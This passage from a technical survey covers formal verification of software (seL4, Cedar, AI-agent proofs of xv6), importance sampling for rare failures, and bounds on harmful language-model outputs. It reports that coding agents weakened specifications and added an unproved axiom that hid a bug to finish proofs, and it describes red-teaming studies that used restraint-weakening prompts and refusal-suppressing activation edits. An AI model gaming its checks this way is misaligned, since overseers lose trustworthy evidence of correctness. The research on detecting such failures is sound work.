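        add (r, a, current time) to the log
        send the transfer
    else:
        refuse
```

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here it is "paid(r) ≤ £5,000 for every recipient r". Only four things can happen:

- **The program starts.** The log is empty, so every total is zero.
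- **Time passes.** Old transfers drop out of the 24-hour window. Every amount is positive, so the totals can only fall.
- **The program refuses a request.** The log stays the same.
- **The program accepts a request.** The total for r becomes paid(r) + a, which the program has just confirmed is at most £5,000. No other total changes.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests. The program also logs each transfer before sending it, so a crash between the two steps can make the total too high but never too low.

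Suppose a programmer drops the condition a > 0 so that the log can record a supplier's refund as a negative payment. On Monday at 9:00 the supplier refunds £5,000, which makes the total −£5,000. At 9:01 the assistant pays the supplier £10,000, and the check passes because the total is now £5,000. At 9:00 on Tuesday the refund leaves the window and the total rises to £10,000. A tester would have to move the clock forward by the right amount to see this, but the proof fails at once because the total can now rise over time without a new payment.

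The proof does not catch a mistake made in both the specification and the code. Each request contains a payee name, copied from the invoice, and an account number. Suppose both the specification and the code use the name as r. A thief can then send invoices from "Smith Ltd", "Smith Limited" and "Smith & Co", all with the same account number, and collect £15,000 in a day. The proof is still valid because no single name receives more than £5,000. If the code used the name but the specification used the account number, the proof would fail and expose the error.

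### The cost of proving seL4

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the program that controls which other programs can reach which memory and devices. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the first complete proof in 2009 covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each line of code verified. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools. The group estimated that repeating the work would take less than 10.

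Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144.

The 2009 proof left out the boot code and 600 lines of assembly, and it assumed that the C compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes later proofs that cover the compiled binary and the enforcement of access control. The developers still run tests, partly because the proof still assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

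Independent testing of another verified program, the C compiler CompCert, suggests that such proofs hold up in practice. The seL4 website quotes researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in those stages of CompCert after six years of processor time.

### What Amazon proved about Cedar

Few companies will spend 25 person-years on a kernel. Amazon chose a less laborious combination of proof and testing for its policy language, Cedar. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes writing a simple model of the policy engine in Lean, proving properties of that model, and testing whether the production program, written in Rust, behaves the same way.

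| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A satisfied "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule | Proof about the model |
| Cedar allows a request only if some rule permits it | Proof about the model |
| The order of the rules makes no difference | Proof about the model |
| Skipping rules that the engine judges irrelevant to a request never changes the decision | Proof about the model |
| A rule that passes validation never causes a type error | Proof about the model, plus random tests of the Rust program |
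| Every function finishes | Proof about the model |
| The Rust program makes the same decisions as the model | Random tests |
| The parser reads rules correctly | Random tests, with no model |

The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs have 5,714 and the Rust program has 15,693. Over four-fifths of the proof text concerns the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. The validator matters because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation, so a "forbid" rule with a misspelled field name would have no effect.

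Amazon runs six hours of random tests on each property every day, usually with millions of inputs. These tests had found 21 bugs by 2024, and work on the proofs had found four. One of the four made the validator run forever on certain inputs that the random tests were extremely unlikely to generate. The tests also missed an error in how the Rust program evaluated "in", the operation that determines, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. No proof about the model could have caught that error, because it was only in the Rust program.

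The developers considered verifying the Rust code directly, but in 2024 they judged that the available tools supported too little of Rust. Running the Lean version in production would have given them few libraries to use and few programmers able to maintain it.

These proofs cover only the engine, so a firm can still write bad rules for it. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes how to translate rules into logic. When a firm rewrites its rules, a solver can then either prove that the old and new versions allow exactly the same requests or find a request on which they differ.

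### How far AI has lowered the cost

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it, a task they call vericoding. They gave nine models over 2,000 tasks in each of three languages, usually with five attempts per task.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
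|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Most of the tasks require only one function and have solutions of under 100 lines. Dafny's solver automates much of the proving, which helps to explain Dafny's lead. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did poorly in Lean mainly because they had learned it from mathematics.

Mathematics and software can share a proof checker, but a software theorem describes one particular program, may itself be wrong, and needs a new proof when the program changes. A mathematical theorem is usually a short statement whose meaning experts already agree on, and its proof stays valid forever. Software theorems also tend to depend on material that exists only within one project. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4, a Hoare triple that language models could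 not prove even after several rounds of error messages.

Results from later in 2026 are much stronger. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. Human proofs of Iris were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by translating 43 software projects into Lean, where no published solutions exist. Within 90 minutes per project, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, wrote code and proofs that met 87% of the individual specifications, but it completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Most of the specifications it failed to meet required finding an invariant shared by many functions.

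The largest result is a proof of xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich completed it in 102 days with Claude Code (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Even if both of them worked on it every day, the proof took less than seven person-months, about 1/45 of the effort for seL4. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing verified security software, estimates a similar reduction in effort, by a factor of 20 to 40.

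The comparison with seL4 favors the AI agents because the seL4 team also had to design a kernel and invent many of its methods, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an existing kernel, the Iris logic and a published model of the processor. They also had to guide the agents closely. When the researchers did not fully understand a problem, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and they had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal.

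In other respects the xv6 proof goes further than the first seL4 proof. It covers the compiled program, the boot code, several processors running at once and sudden power failures. Its main theorem states what the system may print on the console in response to certain commands. It does not show that the system ever prints anything, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. Keeping an assistant's bank password from other programs requires that second property, which seL4's *Verification* page lists as proved for seL4.

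The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq checks them. Agents also make such a proof practical to maintain. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

### The specification and the trusted base

The main objection to easily produced proofs is that they move the difficulty to the specification and the trusted base, where no checker can help. Good evidence supports this. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

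A weak specification is easy to overlook. One example from Ye and colleagues requires that a new bank account have a balance of zero. A program that also deleted every other account would meet this requirement, so the benchmark needs further specifications to rule that out.

An agent trying to finish a proof can also weaken the claim it is supposed to prove. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make it easier to prove, and one added an unproved axiom that hid a bug. At one stage, the theorem about surviving power failures assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it did not show whether files survive. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

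Developers respond partly by keeping the agent from changing the specification. Ye and colleagues copy only the sections the agent may edit into a clean version of the project and reject any new axioms. Kaashoek and Zeldovich keep each function's specification, code and proof in separate files to make clear which ones an agent may change.

They also test the specification itself. In *Vero*, an agent may submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification. This reveals contradictory requirements, but not requirements that are consistent and wrong. Running xv6 in an emulator confirms that it prints output. The firm's owner could test the transfer cap with two payee names and one account number, which would reveal the mistake that the proof missed.

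Another option is to reduce the amount of software that a proof has to assume is correct. The xv6 proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, wrote a policy engine for AI agents in Lean and run that same Lean code, so, unlike Cedar's developers, they do not have to test whether the program matches a separate model. But Tether still relies on the operating system, the software that records what each command does, a network proxy, and Lean's checker and compiler. Its developers had no proof of the part that interprets an agent's commands, so they tested it with random inputs.

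A blocked proof sometimes reveals an error in the trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor when they could not prove that xv6 handled memory correctly. They would not have found the bug this way if it had made the proof easier.

The trusted base for the transfer cap includes the clock. If the clock jumps forward by a day, the 24-hour window empties and the program will pay the same recipient another £5,000 without violating the property that was proved.

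## Estimating the probability of rare failures

No proof covers the taxiing aircraft in real operation, because nobody can specify every image its camera might capture. But its engineers may have records of real journeys, or a simulator that randomly chooses the light, wind and starting position and computes the resulting journey. They can use either to estimate how often the aircraft leaves the taxiway, if failures are common enough to count.

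Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws every run from the operating distribution and estimates the failure rate as the share of runs that fail. It needs about 100 failures to reduce the standard error to 10% of the estimate, which takes about 100 million runs if the failure rate is one in a million. Engineers can find failures much faster by searching for them, but a search doesn't show how often those failures would occur in use.

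### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification, and most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable one. Failure probability estimation measures the probability that any of them occurs. *Algorithms for Validation*, a new textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification and probability estimation as separate techniques.

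Falsification is an optimization problem. If the aircraft must stay within three metres of the centreline, each run's score is 3 minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline in metres. A score of 0.4 means the aircraft came within 40 centimetres of a violation, and a negative score means it violated the requirement. An optimizer changes the wind, light or sensor noise to lower the score. To find likely failures, the engineer can also subtract a multiple of the disturbance's probability from the score, as Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains.

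Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step of a run, the program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure earns the highest total reward.

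Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a commercial planner for driverless trucks. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random noise shifts where the truck perceives the car to be. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30% of noise sequences that brought the two vehicles closest together.

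| Source of the noise | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

All three percentages describe the same truck in the same manoeuvre under different noise. The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause collisions. The noise behind those collisions was far less likely than the noise that the diffusion model found. Its average log probability density was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion model's noise, a gap that corresponds to a factor with hundreds of digits.

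Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues don't convert either percentage into a failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 plain runs give an upper bound of 0.15% on that rate, but only for this manoeuvre and this noise. The noise comes from a limit that the sensors must meet, not from measurements of real sensors.

The collisions are still useful for repairing the planner. Of the nine that the diffusion model produced, four were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and the planner caused the other five. Adaptive stress testing produced less varied collisions, which all followed a similar pattern. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of falsification, which tends to converge on one failure and leave the rest unexplored.

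A search can also return failures that would never happen. If the simulated car may swerve into the truck from any position, the optimizer will produce collisions by making it swerve. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore includes the plausibility of the other driver's behaviour in the reward, so that the search favours failures of the system under test over those caused by unrealistic driving.

Proof methods can speed up the search for failures. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) computes bounds on the behaviour of groups of control decisions, discards the groups that the bounds show to be safe and searches only the rest. On a water tank and an engine controller, this cut the time needed to find violations by up to 98%. The discarded groups are guaranteed to be safe only if the neural network that models the physical system stays within its assumed error.

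### Importance sampling

To get a rate from a search that favours failures, engineers have to correct for the favouring. Recall the team that does half its test runs in low sun, although only 5% of real journeys have low sun. The aircraft fails once in 20 runs in low sun and once in 10,000 in clear light, so the team's raw failure count suggests a rate of 2.5%. The correction counts each low-sun failure as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a failure, and each clear-light failure as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 failures. The expected result is then

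0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.0001 × 1.9 ≈ 0.26%,

which is the true rate.

Importance sampling applies this correction to any choice of test cases. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in the operating distribution, and g(x) its probability in the distribution from which the engineers sample. For a continuous quantity such as wind speed, f and g are probability densities. After n runs x₁, …, xₙ drawn from g, the estimate is

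(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ),

where I(x) is 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it doesn't. Each situation turns up with probability g(x) and counts f(x)/g(x), so on average it contributes f(x), as it should. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that g(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Suppose that whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway depends only on the crosswind, which follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The aircraft leaves the taxiway when the crosswind exceeds 4.75. The probability of this is 1.02 in a million, so plain simulation needs about 98 million runs to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

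Now let the engineers draw the wind from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75. Half of the runs fail, and each failure gets the weight

f(x)/g(x) = e^(11.28 − 4.75x).

A failure at x = 4.75 counts as about 1/79,000 of a failure, and one at x = 5.5, which is much rarer in real use, counts as about 1/2,800,000. The weights vary so little among typical failures that about 540 runs give the same 10% error.

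### A second way to fail

The engineers chose 4.75 because they knew a strong wind from the left is dangerous. Suppose an equally strong wind from the right, below −4.75, also pushes the aircraft off. The true failure rate is then 2.03 in a million. But the same 540 runs will almost certainly give an estimate of about 1.02 in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, because none will include a strong wind from the right.

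The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible repetitions is correct. A run drawn around 4.75 has about one chance in 10²¹ of landing below −4.75, and a failure there would have a weight of about 10¹⁵. Their product is the missing one in a million. But nobody will ever see such a failure in practice, so a hundred repetitions would give estimates that agree with each other and are all about half the true rate.

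Sampling half of the runs around each value solves the problem:

| Sampling distribution | Only wind above 4.75 is dangerous | Wind below −4.75 is dangerous too |
|---|---|---|
| Operating distribution | 98 million runs | 49 million runs |
| Centred on 4.75 | 540 runs | 540 runs report half the true rate |
| Half centred on 4.75, half on −4.75 | 1,180 runs | 540 runs |

Checking both sides takes at most about twice as many runs, so it is worth doing when engineers can foresee the danger. Plain simulation is still a useful check for dangers they miss. Three million plain runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure caused by wind from the right, and one such failure is enough to show that the sampling distribution is wrong.

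*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even as the sampling produces more failures. A rising failure count therefore doesn't show that the estimate is improving.

Automatic methods can make the same mistake. The cross-entropy method moves the sampling distribution towards mild near-failures, which are common, then repeats this with stricter thresholds until it reaches real failures. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the method's estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead adapts a mixture of distributions and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples with known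 formulas. A mixture can still miss a failure region if none of its component distributions has come near it.

When each simulation takes hours, engineers can fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's result, and use it to choose the next run. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) refit the surrogate after each round and use it both to search for failures and to estimate their probability. A surrogate saves the most work when the failure regions are large and smooth, but it may miss a narrow region between two sampled points.

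A more cautious approach replaces the usual margin of error with one that is valid for any number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this with concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average can stray from its expected value. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, requires an upper limit on the weights. In the example with danger from one side only, no failure can have a weight above 1/79,000. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence then takes about 28,000 runs, compared with about 2,100 under the usual approximation.

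The extra runs are useful because the inequality requires the largest weight that any *possible* failure could have. If failures below −4.75 are possible, the weights there have no upper limit and the inequality gives no guarantee, which is the correct result for a team that hasn't ruled out danger from the right. Using the largest observed weight instead would give that team a false guarantee.

### When hundreds of things vary at once

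Real simulations have far more than one random input, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all of them. Suppose the simulator also draws ten quantities that do not affect whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway, such as the temperature and the brightness of the terminal lights. If the engineers shift these too, perhaps because an automatic method moved them by accident, their ratios make the weights vary enormously without adding information. Shifting each of the ten by half a standard deviation raises the number of runs needed from 540 to about 7,700. With a hundred such quantities, the number rises to 46 trillion, far more than plain simulation needs.

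The remedy is to change as little as possible. Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this approach to self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They built a simulation of natural traffic from recorded driving, then trained a neural network to decide when the most dangerous nearby vehicle should make an adversarial move, such as cutting in, and with what probability. That vehicle drove naturally at most moments, and all the others did so throughout. The ratio for natural behaviour is 1, so only a few moments in each run affected the run's weight.

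On a simulated two-lane highway, plain simulation needed 190 million runs of 400 metres each to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The new method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The advantage shrank to a factor of 940 for 25-kilometre trips, on which crashes are more likely.

The car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the adversarial traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million in the natural traffic. Without the weights, the adversarial runs would therefore have overstated the failure rate by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the rates agreed for each type of crash, within the precision of the comparison. That precision was modest, because 234 million natural runs at this rate produce only about 37 crashes. This is enough to estimate the total rate to within about 27% at 90% confidence, but the rate for any one type is less precise.

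In one variant of the training, the crash rate rose steadily, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated how often the car crashes in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues discovered this because their car crashed often enough to check the estimate with plain simulation. For a car that crashes a thousand times less often, the same check would take 190 billion runs.

They also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas testing in natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million on each. Nobody can run 20 million tests to check these estimates, so confidence in them depends on the method having worked in simulation.

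Feng and colleagues call an estimate "unbiased" if its expected value is the same as that of plain simulation of natural traffic. Even a perfect estimate of this kind therefore reflects every error in the simulated traffic. The study varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out weather, among other conditions, so its results don't cover driving in rain.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later simulator from the same university, shows how much an estimate depends on what goes into the simulation. Sun and colleagues ran about 6,000 simulated trips with Autoware, an open-source driving program, and estimated one crash per 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they give for human drivers. They gave Autoware the true position of every object and the true state of every traffic light, so the estimate excludes errors from cameras and other sensors.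 The rate could be higher with real sensors, or lower if the simulated drivers are more aggressive than real ones. Sun and colleagues don't give a margin of error or compare the estimate with Autoware's record on real roads.

### Checking a simulator against the field

Small errors in the operating distribution can cause large errors in the probability of a rare failure. In the crosswind example, with danger from one side only, if the real standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure rate rises from 1.0 to 7.9 in a million. If it is 0.9, the rate falls to 0.065 in a million. So if the standard deviation is known only to within 10%, the highest possible failure rate is about 120 times the lowest.

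The engineers would need about 200 independent wind measurements to estimate the standard deviation to within 10%, and about 19,000 to estimate it to within 1%. Even a 1% error leaves the failure rate uncertain by about a quarter. That figure also assumes that the bell curve describes extreme winds correctly, and 19,000 measurements would almost certainly include none above 4.75 to check this against. The 10% error reported for importance sampling after 540 runs measures only how precisely the engineers have calculated their model's failure rate, and includes none of this uncertainty about the wind.

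A team can check a simulator in stages, starting with what it can measure most often:

1. **Compare the inputs.** Park or tow the aircraft at surveyed positions, photograph the taxiway, and compare the network's errors on the real pictures with its errors on simulated pictures of the same places. Record how long errors last as well as how large they are.
2. **Replay real journeys.** Give the simulator the recorded starting position, wind and light of a journey, and compare the simulated path with the real one.
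3. **Compare near misses.** Real departures from the taxiway are too rare to count, but drifts of more than one or two metres may not be. Their frequency should match at each distance and in each kind of weather.
4. **Predict something new.** Before the aircraft first taxis at another airport, write down how often the simulator expects it to drift past each distance. Then compare the prediction with the records.

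The last stage matters because a simulator can match the data used to build it and still be wrong elsewhere. Sun and colleagues, for instance, adjust how often their simulated drivers misbehave until the overall accident rate matches real crash statistics. This makes the traffic more realistic, but the match isn't independent evidence of realism.

A simulator can also match the total number of real crashes only because its errors for different crash types cancel out. If 60 of every 100 real crashes are rear-end collisions but only 40 of every 100 simulated crashes are, a car that avoids every rear-end collision would prevent 60% of crashes in reality but 40% in the simulator. Crash statistics are also limited for checking a simulator because they mostly describe how people drive around other human drivers, and people may drive differently around a driverless car.

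Near misses help only if they have the same causes as the failures. Drift caused by wind grows as the wind rises, so its frequency at one and two metres is some guide to its frequency at three. But if the aircraft leaves the taxiway because the network mistakes a fresh line of tar for the centreline, there may be no warning at smaller distances. If the simulator's builders didn't include tar, this failure has zero probability in the simulation, and no choice of sampling distribution or weights can correct that.

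### Combining prior evidence with failure-free operation

Data from real operation reflect the tar, the rain and everything else the simulator leaves out, but they are slow to collect. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 journeys requires 30,000 journeys without a failure. A team that already has good simulation results and proofs about parts of the system might reasonably hope to need fewer journeys.

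Bayesian inference can combine the two, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how strongly the assessor believes in every possible failure rate before seeing the operating data. Few people can defend a prior in that much detail. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and, for convenience, chooses an exponential curve that fits this belief. Under that curve, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 10,000 is only one in ten billion. Before the first journey, the assessor would already be almost certain that the system meets the target, purely because of the shape of the curve.

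Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses whichever prior distribution is consistent with that statement and least favourable to the system. Suppose that the assessor has a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to know whether it is at most a less demanding target b. The least favourable distribution puts all of the confidence θ exactly at ε, and all of the remaining doubt just above b. That is the worst case because a system that barely misses the target is the bad system most likely to survive a long test. After n journeys without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

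θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With ε = 1 in 100,000 and b = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Prior confidence θ | After 10,000 journeys | After 30,000 journeys | Journeys needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 93.7% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 62.3% | 57,100 |
| 1% | 2.4% | 13.1% | 83,800 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more journeys than the 3/n rule requires. One who starts with 90% needs about a quarter as many, so the prior evidence replaces some 24,000 journeys. This relies heavily on a judgement about simulations and proofs. If the assessor can't explain why the starting figure should be 90% and not 50%, they should report a confidence between 71% and 96% after 10,000 journeys.

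If the target b equals ε, the two powers in the formula cancel and the result is θ, however many journeys succeed. For an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, successful operation can raise confidence in weaker claims, but not in that one, unless the prior evidence gives more information about how the remaining 10% is spread over higher rates. This is because the worst-case assumption allows the true rate to lie just above the claimed one.

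For conventional software, assessors sometimes use an even stronger prior belief, that the program may contain no faults and so have a failure rate of exactly zero. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this applies to machine learning, because failures of learned models are too easy to find. For the camera network, the assessor has to justify a small positive rate instead.

A single failure reduces the confidence in the target to zero, because the least favourable distribution assigns the confidence θ to a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. To get a usable answer, the assessor must also state the lowest plausible rate. For an assessor who started at 90% confidence and sets that rate at one in a million, one failure in 30,000 journeys reduces the confidence from 99.3% to 64%.

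The calculation assumes that the journeys are independent draws from the operating distribution, and that the prior evidence doesn't already include them. If the engineers tuned the simulator on the first 5,000 journeys and used its results to justify the 90%, those journeys can't count towards n. Retraining the network resets n to zero. If an assessor can still defend a prior confidence of 90% in the retrained network, they would need another 83 days without a failure, at a hundred journeys a day, to get back to 95%.

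## Bounding what a language model will output

The proof of the transfer cap holds no matter what the assistant's language model writes. But the cap can't stop the model from writing an email that discloses a colleague's illness, so the validator also needs to know how likely such an email is.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token answers. A computer checking a billion billion a second would need more than 10⁷⁴ years to check them all. Nobody has made bound propagation work on transformers the size of these models either.

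The value of a bound depends on which prompts it covers. A bound for a single prompt only has to account for the random choice of tokens. A bound over a distribution of prompts also depends on how often users send each one. A bound for every possible prompt has to hold for whatever an attacker writes. Suppose the assistant discloses personal data in 1% of its answers. It may do so 1% of the time on every prompt, or every time on one prompt in a hundred. Both cases have the same average, but in the second an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts always succeeds.

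### Exploring the most probable answers to one prompt

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the assistant has to deal with a suspicious invoice, and the specification forbids it to approve payment. If the model begins with "Hold" 95% of the time and then stops in 74% of those cases, the complete answer "Hold" has a probability of 0.95 × 0.74, or about 70%. A verifier can look for the most probable answers first:

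1. Start from the empty answer, when compliance could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.
2. Take the most probable unresolved prefix (the beginning of an answer) and run the model on it once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. When the most probable unresolved item is a complete answer, check it against the specification and add its probability to the compliant or the violating total.
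4. Stop when every unresolved item is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

If the outputs "Hold" (70%) and "Hold for review" (20%) comply and "Pay" (4%) doesn't, the remaining 6% is unresolved, so the probability of compliance is between 90% and 96%. These limits are certain, whereas a confidence interval can be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a practical verifier and proves that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. The number of runs stays manageable even with a huge vocabulary. At any length, fewer than 1,000 prefixes can have a probability above 0.001, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. A limit of 32 tokens therefore means at most 32,000 runs.

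The bounds can still be wide when the search finishes. If the model chose among four equally likely tokens at every step, each five-token prefix would have a probability of 1/1,024, just below the tolerance. The verifier would stop after 341 runs without having resolved any answers.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts that asked them to continue a provocative text. Each prompt also contained instructions meant to weaken the model's restraint. The table gives average bounds on the probability that a 32-token answer is free of toxic language, as judged by an automatic classifier. The last column comes from a simpler verifier that samples complete answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones.

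| Model | BEAVER's bounds | Width in points | Bounds from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4% to 90.8% | 22.4 | 65.4% to 99.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.6% to 78.6% | 22.0 | 55.2% to 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% to 39.4% | 39.0 | 0.2% to 97.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% to 31.7% | 28.6 | 2.0% to 95.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2% to 23.7% | 21.5 | 1.1% to 97.2% |

The comparison slightly favours BEAVER, because the sampling verifier stops as soon as it can classify a prompt. Even so, BEAVER gives much stronger evidence of danger. It shows that at least 76% of the Llama model's probability on these prompts goes to toxic answers, while sampling shows only that at least 3% does.

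BEAVER is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. To prove that violations occur at most once in 10,000 answers, it would have to resolve 99.99% of the probability, and these bounds leave more than 20% unresolved. One cause is that BEAVER saves memory by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, up to 99% of the total probability, and treating the rest as unresolved. Over 32 tokens, this alone can leave up to 27% of the probability unresolved.

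The other two tasks were to complete C or C++ code without a known type of security flaw, and to avoid revealing any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email archive. The method works with any property that a program can decide from the answer alone, but it needs the model's token probabilities, which a firm that rents its model may not get. It is also limited to short answers, so it might work well for a choice among five approved payment accounts but not for a full email.

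Some models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and those chains are too long to explore this way. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled the chains and bounded the answer that followed each one. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the chains that contained secure draft code led to an answer with more than a 10% chance of being insecure, a risk that someone checking only the reasoning would have missed.

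### Harmful answers that sampling rarely finds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search specifically for harmful answers. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples and use the difference to choose which prefixes to extend. A poor choice wastes effort but can't invalidate the result, because the total probability of the harmful answers found is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives a harmful answer.

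For one dangerous request to Microsoft's Phi-4, 1,000 tokens of ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of about 26% on the probability of harm. With the same budget, the directed search proved that this probability was at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the true value could be anywhere between the two. On smaller Llama models, the best lower bound was about one in a million. Most of these tests crudely counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms. A lower bound also can't show that a prompt is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the method, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did, and none as safe.

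Rare harmful answers matter when people can repeat a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

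They then estimated the probability for each request by importance sampling, drawing the answers from an unsafe version of the model whose activations they had altered to make refusal less likely. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But ordinary sampling can't check the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. Importance sampling may also miss a second way to fail, as in the crosswind example.

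Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects on the estimated risk. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 19%, about 200,000 times higher. A tight bound for one prompt may therefore be almost useless for judging the risk from a similar one.

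### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

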